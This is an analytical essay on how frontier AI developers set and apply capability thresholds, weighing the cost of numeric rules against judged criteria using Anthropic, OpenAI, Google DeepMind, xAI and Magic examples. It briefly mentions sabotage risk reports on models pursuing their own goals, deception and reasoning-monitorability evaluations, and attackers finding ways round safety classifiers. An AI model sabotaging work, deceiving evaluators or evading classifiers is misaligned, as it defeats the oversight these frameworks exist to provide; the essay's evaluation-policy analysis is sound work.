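By May 2025 the policy described its thresholds mostly in words. One was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised continuing assessment.

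SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI developers manage risk, criticised Anthropic's October 2024 policy for replacing precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with vague descriptions. It argued that the policy gave too little concrete detail about evaluations and safeguards, which made the company less transparent and less accountable, and that the public in effect had to trust Anthropic to manage them properly. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* went further and called the new policy "almost maximally flexible", because employees would design the tests as they went along.

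The critics are right that the second policy made Anthropic's decisions harder for outsiders to predict. An outsider who saw the results could check whether a model had passed half the tasks under the first policy, but has to judge an argument under the second. Still, the 2023 numbers offered less certainty than SaferAI's comparison suggests. The misuse threshold had never contained a number, the five tasks were placeholders, and the company could not measure its buffer. Anthropic removed the policy's only numeric capability threshold, which it no longer believed marked a serious danger.

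Secrecy makes the comparison harder. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but it treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. People with access to the list may therefore have had something closer to a rule than the public did. A detailed public threshold for weapons could show attackers which steps matter most. The cost model in the previous section omits this risk, which may justify a vague public text even when a precise one would be easy to write.

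Anthropic's policy of July 2026 goes further. Besides leaving the choice of evaluations open, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the safeguards that will be necessary, and that it had found a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid. It hoped to make its recommendations more specific over time, so its claim is about the current cost of specification and does not rule out numerical thresholds once researchers know more.

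Some of the descriptions have already become more detailed. In April 2026 Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May the threshold has depended on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic says a well-resourced team would have to be able to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and compares the team's chances with what they would be if only the best AI models of 2023 existed. The threshold now includes weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

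These details narrow the question considerably, but they don't specify a test or a score. An evaluator still has to decide whether the model is as good as the missing specialist. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold has become more precise, but evaluators still determine most of its content when they judge the model.

### Figures in the automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains more figures than any other recent threshold, yet Anthropic has had to keep revising the wording. In May 2025 it set the higher of its two research thresholds at two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold in an average year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, which it rounded to about 1,000-fold.

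The 35 was the product of three estimates. Computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training run contributed 3-fold. The company called the last figure an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. Any error in the baseline is squared, so the threshold was much less certain than it appeared as a single figure.

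In February 2026 Anthropic returned to the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one, which it had to clarify in April. Its later policies give ninefold yearly growth only as an illustration, so they no longer fix the baseline rate.

The April wording had another problem. Anthropic compared the rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI tools brought it back up. It would then be twice as fast as expected without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, because the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The rate must now also be double the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic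 also required that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, where the April text said only that it "could". It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A model can also cross the threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify. The factor of five limits the cost of the replacement, but it does not help an evaluator decide whether the model could do all the work. No company is likely to test this directly by replacing its whole research staff with the model for a year.

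Anthropic could turn the doubling into a rule, but it would have to name an index of AI capabilities, fix the normal yearly gain on that index, set the period of measurement, and replace the judgment about whether automation caused the change. It would also need reason to believe that the index tracks the kind of progress that makes self-improvement dangerous. It would therefore have to find a valid measure and justify a cut-off, the same difficult work that the 2023 threshold required.

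### Thresholds at other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rely mainly on descriptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that, for AI self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer. It also notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the evaluations. OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model.

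Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without further protection. The April 2026 version added a new kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

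The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025. It classed Meta's thresholds as qualitative and xAI's as quantitative. The table below uses its comparison for those two companies and ranks the frameworks by how much they settle in advance, from most to least. The lower rows differ only slightly.

| Developer and date of framework | What the framework settles in advance | What someone must still judge |
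|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Which safeguards to change if the model misses a target |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Descriptions of dangerous abilities, with a doubled rate of progress and a cost factor of five for automated research | Which evidence to use, and whether the model fits the description |
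| OpenAI, April 2025 | Descriptions of High and Critical capability, with a more quantitative baseline for Critical self-improvement | Which test results amount to each level |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Descriptions of critical capability levels, with tracked levels in some domains | Whether the model has reached a level |
| Meta, July 2025 | Threat scenarios, and whether to release the model, withhold it or stop development | Whether the model gives significant help, and whether it uniquely enables a scenario |

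xAI's thresholds look most like rules, but the Future of Life Institute found no link between its figures and any particular threat scenario or safeguard. The figures also measure what a model does rather than what it is able to do. A model that could give expert help with a weapon would meet the first target if it refused 96 out of 100 restricted questions. That is useful information about the refusals, but it is not a capability threshold, and a thief who retrained the model could remove the refusals.

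The company could fix these figures without tracing a route to harm or drawing out the model's full ability, which helps explain how it could be so exact. Such a figure may not be enough under the European Union's Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign the Code commit to making their thresholds measurable, leaving safety margins and justifying why their approach keeps the risk acceptable. That justification requires most of the costly work that a developer could skip if it only had to set a number.

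## The cost of judging each model against a criterion

A developer that describes a threshold in words avoids much of the specification cost, but has to pay to judge each new model that might have crossed it. Evaluators usually begin with cheap tests. If the results are inconclusive, they can ask experts or run a trial with human participants. Staff then write up the evidence, and senior officers decide. At Anthropic, those officers are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

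The worked example used a cost of $1 million per model for all this. One release can require several determinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, Critical cybersecurity capability and High self-improvement capability. The difficulty of each depends on the subject.

### Biological weapons: from quick tests to a laboratory trial

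In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the risk was high.

The first evidence in such a case comes from tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer use these tests to argue that a model was safe, but passing them was not strong evidence that a model was dangerous.

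Some invented figures show how a test loses its value in this way. Suppose evaluators begin with a 30 percent chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a weapon, and that a model with this ability passes the test 99 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance to 81 percent and a fail cuts it to less than 1 percent. Suppose that a few years later models know much more biology, and 80 percent of those without the ability pass too. A pass then raises the chance only from 30 to 35 percent. A fail would still cut it to 2 percent, but only about 14 percent of models would fail.

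Anthropic turned on the safeguards without waiting for better evidence. They included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, and the company produced a report on them the same month. It later said that the report had helped it understand the risks, and used it as the starting point for its regular Risk Reports. Some of the work of writing up a determination is therefore analysis that the developer needs anyway.

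Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which participants did practical laboratory work instead of answering questions. Random assignment to groups let researchers attribute a difference in success to the model. In February 2026, nine months after the safeguards took effect, Anthropic still described the results as ambiguous. One reason was that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

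A slow trial is more useful for justifying safeguards than for clearing the latest model, because a stronger model may be released before the trial ends. If the trial finds that the tested model gives novices a lot of help, the stronger model probably does too, but if it finds little help, the stronger model may still be dangerous.

Any trial of this kind also needs enough participants to detect an effect. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete the laboratory work unaided, and a model's help doubles that to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, researchers need about 435 people in each group. If the work were easier, so that 30 percent succeeded unaided and 60 percent with the model, about 42 people in each group would be enough. Researchers can save a lot of money by testing easier steps, but someone then has to judge how far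 help with an easy step would take a person towards a weapon.

### When neither low nor high risk can be shown

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Nobody can argue convincingly either that a model's risk is low or that it is high. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of danger is above 1 percent. Competent evaluators estimate that chance at between 5 and 40 percent. The safeguards apply if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1 percent, but not if somebody else has to show that danger is more likely than not. Settling whether 10 or 30 percent is the better estimate would not change the outcome under either burden.

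A framework can describe a capability in detail and still leave it unclear whether a model needs safeguards, unless it also assigns the burden of proof. In practice, Anthropic placed the burden on showing that risk was low. When models approached a threshold and the company was unsure whether they had passed it, it applied the safeguards.

Anthropic could do this in 2025 because it could introduce the third level at what it considers a reasonable cost to its operations. It doubts that the same will hold for higher levels, where some of the protections may be impossible for a single company. In the example, if the safeguards cost $1 billion instead of $20 million, they would be worth having only if the chance of danger were above 50 percent, so an estimate between 5 and 40 percent would count against them. Evidence that justifies a cheap precaution may not justify a very expensive one, so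 a burden of proof that works well at one level may not suit the next.

A developer may also face different burdens of proof with different audiences. Anthropic needed only to doubt that a model was safe to apply its own safeguards, but it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading them. That required evidence that risk was high, which is one reason a trial could be valuable even after the safeguards were in place.

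If the developer only has to decide about its own model, a precautionary burden can make the decision cheaper. Suppose safeguards cost $5 million and a trial costs $1 million. The trial is worth paying for only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of showing that the safeguards are unnecessary. If the quick tests have already made that unlikely, the developer can skip the trial and install the safeguards. The developer therefore has some choice over how much to spend on judging its model against the criterion, and it will spend less where installing unnecessary safeguards is cheap.

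### Automated research: when the tests ran out

The determination on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 depended much more on opinion. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a member of METR's staff, explains that Anthropic had used tests to rule this out for earlier models. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model did not meet the threshold.

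A survey like this takes very little time. Even if each researcher had spent a full working day on the question, the total would have been 128 hours. The researchers also knew the job and had used the model themselves, so their opinion was relevant evidence. But they had to imagine the model doing the whole job, including parts nobody had yet tried it on. According to the post, outsiders may also understandably distrust a developer's survey of its own employees.

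Anthropic was uneasy about relying on such subjective assessments and took a further precaution that made the determination matter less. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explained how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold.

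"Clearly more capable than Opus 4.5" is also a judged criterion, but it is much easier to apply than the question about researchers because evaluators only have to compare two existing models. Anthropic may write some unnecessary reports as a result, but this is a fairly minor form of over-inclusion.

By the autumn of 2026 the difficult question had become whether Anthropic met the higher research threshold, which requires the rate of AI progress to double in a way that researchers can plausibly attribute to automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR had spent a few months investigating the question with unusually deep access to the company.

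METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The threshold is in the middle of that interval. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

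A more accurate measurement would narrow the interval but leave some disagreements. Someone would still have to decide whether METR's comparison period can serve as the policy's baseline, since researchers were already using AI tools during part of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence also had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

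Outsiders cannot easily repeat that judgment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore learn roughly what kind of evidence METR used, but they have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

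### Cyberattacks: a clearer case

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown weaknesses in a web browser and the core of an operating system, and produced working attacks.

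*Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, explains that a skilled researcher may need weeks to find one unknown weakness in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra could do this work without a person directing each step. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Astra's Critical rating meant that it needed safeguards during development as well as before release.

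OpenAI set out its evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The section on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after sections on subjects such as reliability, deception and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published independent evidence in December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of runs.

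| Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can break into the network reliably, since a model that succeeded only three times in four would have had about a 3 percent chance of such a streak. The runs were also cheap. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

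The results still needed interpretation, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. Switching off safeguards is appropriate for measuring what a model can do, but it means the results do not apply directly to the public version. The missing defenders and the head start matter more, because a real company might have noticed the attack or been harder to break into. The institute nevertheless saw the results as showing a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. OpenAI's own tests had involved flaws in real software, so the Critical rating did not depend on this one simulation.

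The evidence on hacking was clearer than the evidence in biology because the test closely resembled the harm. Evaluators can run real software on a simulated network and see whether the model breaks in, without anyone getting hurt. In a biology laboratory trial, they have to infer from a harmless task whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and each additional participant needs time, equipment and supervision.

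It also helped that OpenAI was trying to show that a model had a capability. One success shows that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators used poor prompts or stopped too early. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are consistent with its lower rating, but they don't rule out that someone could have got better results from it. For the same reason, a test that a model has fully solved can be excellent evidence that a capability exists, even if it is useless for ruling that capability out. Anthropic's tests for automated research were less useful for showing that a capability exists, because even a perfect score on short research tasks does not show that a model could do a researcher's whole job.

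### Whether measurement is becoming more expensive

Frameworks mostly need tests that can rule out dangerous capabilities, and those tests are becoming more expensive to make. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. To find a model's limit, evaluators need tasks that are too long for it, and they usually have to pay people to do those tasks first.

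METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for new models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased METR's collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Yet *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80 percent of the tasks. METR's central estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval extended to 60 hours because so few tasks were hard enough to show where the model would fail.

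The post also estimates that if METR extended the collection by 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two people do each one, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. If test tasks had to lengthen as fast as time horizons, the human hours would grow about tenfold in a year, and the cost would rise to $10 million. Long before that, evaluators would presumably use fewer tasks or rougher estimates of human time, and accept a less reliable measure.

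Staff time is a constraint as well as money. Faisal reports that experts spent five months building the AI Security Institute's simulated network and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The new models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Running the test costs almost nothing compared with building it, but the institute can no longer use it to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a much stronger successor. METR also has limited staff, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or skip them.

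Work that requires judgment is harder still to measure, because computers can't mark the answers. Experts have to read every one, so each new model adds to the cost. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

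Some trials with people are fairly quick. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

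This design compares two models, so it does not directly show whether either has crossed a threshold. But if evaluators have already carefully assessed the older model, a comparison can help them decide how much of that work applies to the newer one. Even this research lagged behind model releases, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by the time METR published its pilot.

The post on benchmarks predicts that, if progress continues at its recent pace, by mid-2027 no score on a test from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Developers would then have to keep building harder tests, rely more on opinion and trials, or shift from trying to show that models lack these capabilities to showing that their safeguards work.

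### Measuring and interpreting

A numeric threshold still has most of these problems. Measuring a model produces a result, such as a score or the difference between two groups in a trial. Interpreting means deciding whether that result fits the threshold's wording. A numeric threshold removes most of the interpretation from individual determinations, but somebody still has to measure the model.

Suppose safeguards apply to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, and METR measures a model at 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. Evaluators can ignore this problem if the threshold specifies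 METR's method, because 27 is less than 40, but if they have to judge the model against a criterion, they must decide how much the possible error matters.

Evaluators also have to decide which measurements are relevant. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An evaluator who relied on the benchmarks could judge a model very differently from one who relied on the internal data. The author of a numeric threshold also has to choose between them, but only once, as part of the specification cost.

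| Work | Examples of its cost | Does a numeric threshold need it for each model? |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Five months for the simulated network; over $1 million for human times on 50 long tasks | No, but the developer must replace a test that has become too easy |
| Running tests | About $50 for the fastest run on the simulated network | Yes |
| Trials with people | Months for a large biology study; eight active hours per person in METR's pilot | Only if the threshold is a trial result |
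| Asking experts for an overall opinion | A survey of 16 researchers for Opus 4.6 | No |
| Weighing conflicting evidence | Part of METR's investigation of a few months at Anthropic | Mostly no, because the author did this when choosing the number |
| Writing up the result and deciding | A long system card or risk report | Yes, though the reasoning can be shorter |

The worked example assumed that a determination cost $0.2 million under a numeric threshold and $1 million under a judged criterion. That difference is plausible if the number comes from a quick test. Suppose instead that the threshold is a success rate in a laboratory trial, which costs $0.7 million to run for each model, and that a judged criterion requires the same trial plus $0.3 million of interpretation. The numeric threshold then saves only $0.3 million per model. If every release requires a determination, it takes 20 releases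 to recover the $6 million specification cost, instead of 7.5.

For Opus 4.6, a judged criterion may even have been cheaper to apply than a number. The existing tests had become too easy, so a numeric threshold would have required new ones, whereas the company could survey its researchers almost immediately. In the cost model, e would then be negative, and a numeric threshold could never recover its cost through cheaper adjudication. The threshold might still be worth having because it would provide better evidence than 16 opinions, which are a weak basis for deciding that a model cannot do a researcher's job.

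## How often a threshold is applied and how long it lasts

In the worked example, a numeric threshold breaks even after 10 releases if developers always find out in advance how it will apply. A real threshold may never be applied to that many releases, because developers may release models too slowly or replace the threshold too soon.

### Counting similar cases

Kaplow treats frequency as central because the extra cost of a rule arises once, while the savings arise every time somebody acts under it. In his example of waste disposal, dry cleaners and garages all throw away the same few fluids, and a small business could hardly work out the environmental effects for itself, so it makes sense to specify the permitted methods in advance. For a rarely used substance, most of the situations that a detailed rule would cover may never arise.

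For a rule to be worth writing in advance, the cases it covers have to be similar as well as numerous. Counting reported disputes leaves out the people who comply, but it can also make a rule look more useful than it would be. Courts hear many negligence claims, but Kaplow notes that some kinds involve unique situations that were unlikely ever to arise. A rule written in advance for one of those situations would probably never be used.

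A numeric threshold saves staff time mainly when it is unclear which side of the line a model falls on. Staff could classify a small model far below the threshold in minutes even under a criterion that required judgment, and the same is true of a new model clearly stronger than one already over the line. Ten releases therefore count as ten uses of the threshold only if the same test and cut-off would help to decide each case.

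A threshold can also be applied to the same model more than once. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and a developer may want to check a model several times during training.

### Adding lifetime

If a developer tests r releases a year and a threshold lasts L years, the number of uses, n, is at most rL. The table applies this limit to a threshold that lasts 13 months, using the example's specification cost of $6 million and saving of $0.6 million per release.

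| Tested releases a year | Months needed to reach 10 releases | Releases in 13 months | Net result after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 4.3 | Loss of $3.4 million |
| 8 | 15 | 8.7 | Loss of $0.8 million |
| 12 | 10 | 13 | Gain of $1.8 million |
| 25 | 4.8 | 27.1 | Gain of $10.3 million |

Recent release rates at single developers seem to be in the upper half of this table. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026 and four more frontier models (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) by November, which is more than five a year. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 1 September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December, which suggests a rate of at least four a year. These figures are minimums because both companies may have released other models that needed a determination. At five a year, a single developer would need two years to reach 10 releases.

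Developers that share a threshold reach 10 releases sooner. METR's survey found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, but some of those developers are well behind the frontier, and their models would not be close to a shared threshold. If three developers were near it and each released five models a year, they would reach 10 releases in eight months. At the same rate, all nine would take less than three months. The previous sections treated sharing as a way to divide the work of specifying a threshold, but it also allows a threshold to be used often enough to justify that work before it goes out of date.

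### How often Anthropic has changed its thresholds

Anthropic publishes the effective date of each version of its policy and a summary of most changes. The entry for July 2026 comes from the later policy discussed above.

| Version and effective date | Changes to capability thresholds | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First thresholds, including the numeric one for autonomous replication | First safeguards and testing schedule |
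| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Replication became a checkpoint, and the prespecified tests went | Interval between tests rose from three months to six |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; automated research split into two levels | Commitment to reconsider thresholds whenever the company moves to stronger safeguards |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | None | Narrower list of insiders whom the third level of security must stop |
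| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Thresholds restated in a complete rewrite | Regular Risk Reports and a published safety roadmap |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Doubled rate of research progress clarified | Clearer statement that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors |
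| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised | New approach to updates about individual models between regular reports |
| July 2026 | Further conditions for the doubled rate of progress | Not compared here |

Anthropic's first set of thresholds lasted almost 13 months. The next change came five and a half months later, and the one after that came almost 11 months later. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic changed its thresholds four times, though not always the same ones.

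These intervals cannot be used directly as L in the formula, because a revision ends a threshold's economic life only if somebody has to repeat the research behind it. The April clarification would have cost very little, and Anthropic did not think it significantly changed the policy's substance. The May revision went further and changed which attackers and weapons the threshold covered. If Anthropic had spent millions on a trial to turn the April wording into a test score, it might have needed another trial a few weeks later.

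Nearly all of these revisions also concern judged criteria. The only numeric capability threshold lasted 13 months. When Anthropic replaced it, the company's page referred to overviews of capability assessments for two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three-month schedule allowed about four rounds of tests in that time. Four uses would still be far fewer than the 10 needed to recover a drafting cost of $6 million, but this threshold consisted of placeholder tasks and probably cost much less than that to write. If it cost $1 million and saved $0.6 million per use, two uses would have recovered the cost.

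### How fast a benchmark score expires

AI progress can make a threshold's test useless even if the developer leaves the threshold's text alone. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the set came out in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version by September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the test was revised, but it clearly went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months.

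The useful part of that period was even shorter. If the best score rose along an S-shaped curve, it would have passed 20 percent about three months after launch and 80 percent about six months after that. A developer testing eight releases a year would have had only about four models in that range, where the test separates models well.

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so its history does not show how long a test of weapons knowledge would stay useful. A developer could also make a test last longer by choosing one that is much too hard for current models. But for most of that time every model would score close to zero, and staff could have reached the same determination with little effort and no test.

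Import AI (2024), a newsletter on AI research, reported in July that Magic, a startup that builds coding models, had published an "AGI Readiness Policy". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Magic used a coding benchmark in the policy and promised to have a full set of protections by the time it deployed models beyond the current frontier of coding ability.

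*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the benchmark score at which Magic committed to expanding its safety policy. If a model finished training with a score above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from competitive programming websites, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before much further development or any public release. Magic could also trigger the commitment based on private software engineering benchmarks.

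By 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had stopped running LiveCodeBench on new releases because the benchmark no longer separated them. The top model on its *LiveCodeBench* page, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 90.52 percent, and the next two scored above 89 percent. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so a 2026 score does not measure exactly what a 2024 score did. Still, a model that scored 55 percent would now be far behind the leaders. Magic had chosen the benchmark to show whether its models might set a new record for dangerous capabilities, and a score of 50 percent can no longer show that.

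The number may still have been a sensible choice. Magic took an existing public test and a round figure, so specifying the threshold must have cost almost nothing. The threshold also had to work only once, since its purpose was to make the company write a fuller policy, including thresholds that would apply during training. Little money is wasted if such a threshold expires quickly. A developer risks wasting more if it spends years and millions of dollars finding the right cut-off for a test that models will soon solve.

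### Recurring questions and events that may happen once

Some parts of a safety framework are applied far more often than capability thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards against misuse, including AI classifiers that screen requests and answers. The company expected to update the classifiers regularly as its monitoring, paid testers and outside bug-hunters found new ways to get round them. Each update raises much the same question of whether the new classifier blocks the newly discovered attacks and still blocks the old ones.

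If a fixed test procedure for these updates costs $1 million to write and saves $50,000 per update, it pays for itself after 20 updates. A company that updates its classifiers every week would get there in less than five months, even if it released no new model. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so the list of attacks in the test has to grow, but the procedure for running the test and deciding who reviews the results can stay the same. Anthropic planned to send edge cases to human reviewers, which is reasonable for cases too rare to justify the cost of writing a rule.

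Deadlines are also well suited to numerical rules. A company that must publish a report every six months can follow the same rule for every report, whatever its models can do. A deadline may become too long if models start to improve much faster between reports. It can also be too short from the start, as Anthropic decided about its three-month testing interval. But changing three months to six takes almost no work, so neither problem is a strong reason to avoid a fixed deadline.

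The full automation of AI research is very different because a company can stop needing its human researchers only once, unless it later loses the ability to do without them. The question of whether this has happened recurs with every strong model, but the cases are not very similar, since the main evidence went from short tests to a staff survey and then to METR's investigation. Like Kaplow's negligence disputes, they may be numerous but have too little in common to justify a rule.

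A numerical threshold that is used only once could still be worth its cost. If it led a developer to prepare in time, and that preparation were worth $20 million to society, a single use would easily cover a cost of $6 million. But this depends on the number being roughly right, and nobody has an earlier example of fully automated research to check it against.

### Fon and Parisi on obsolescence

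The inequalities in Kaplow's appendix treat n as given and have no term for a law going out of date. *On the optimal specificity of legal rules* (Fon and Parisi 2007) combines how often a law is applied and how soon it goes out of date in one model. An earlier working paper, *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (Fon and Parisi 2004), sets out the mathematics in detail.

Their lawmaker chooses a level of specificity, s, which is how much detail to put in the law instead of leaving it to judges. Unlike Kaplow, they treat rules and standards as opposite ends of a scale of precision. But since more specificity in their model means more work for the lawmaker and less for the judge, it is also a fair measure of how much the law settles in advance. The lawmaker chooses s to make this total as large as possible:

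N·V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N·C(s, σ, κ)

N is the number of times the law is applied, V is its average value per application, F is the cost of making it and C is the cost of judging one case. The Greek letters are conditions the lawmaker can't control: the rate of obsolescence (ω), the difficulty of legislating (λ), the specialisation of courts (σ) and the complexity of the subject (κ).

More detail makes a law more valuable to the people who follow it and cheaper to apply, though each further detail helps less than the last. More detail also makes the law dearer to write, at an increasing rate. The best level is where one more unit of detail costs exactly as much as it brings in over all N applications. Using subscripts for the effect of that extra unit, the condition is

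N·(V_s − C_s) = F_s

C_s is negative, because detail lowers the cost of judging, so subtracting it adds the saving to the gain in value.

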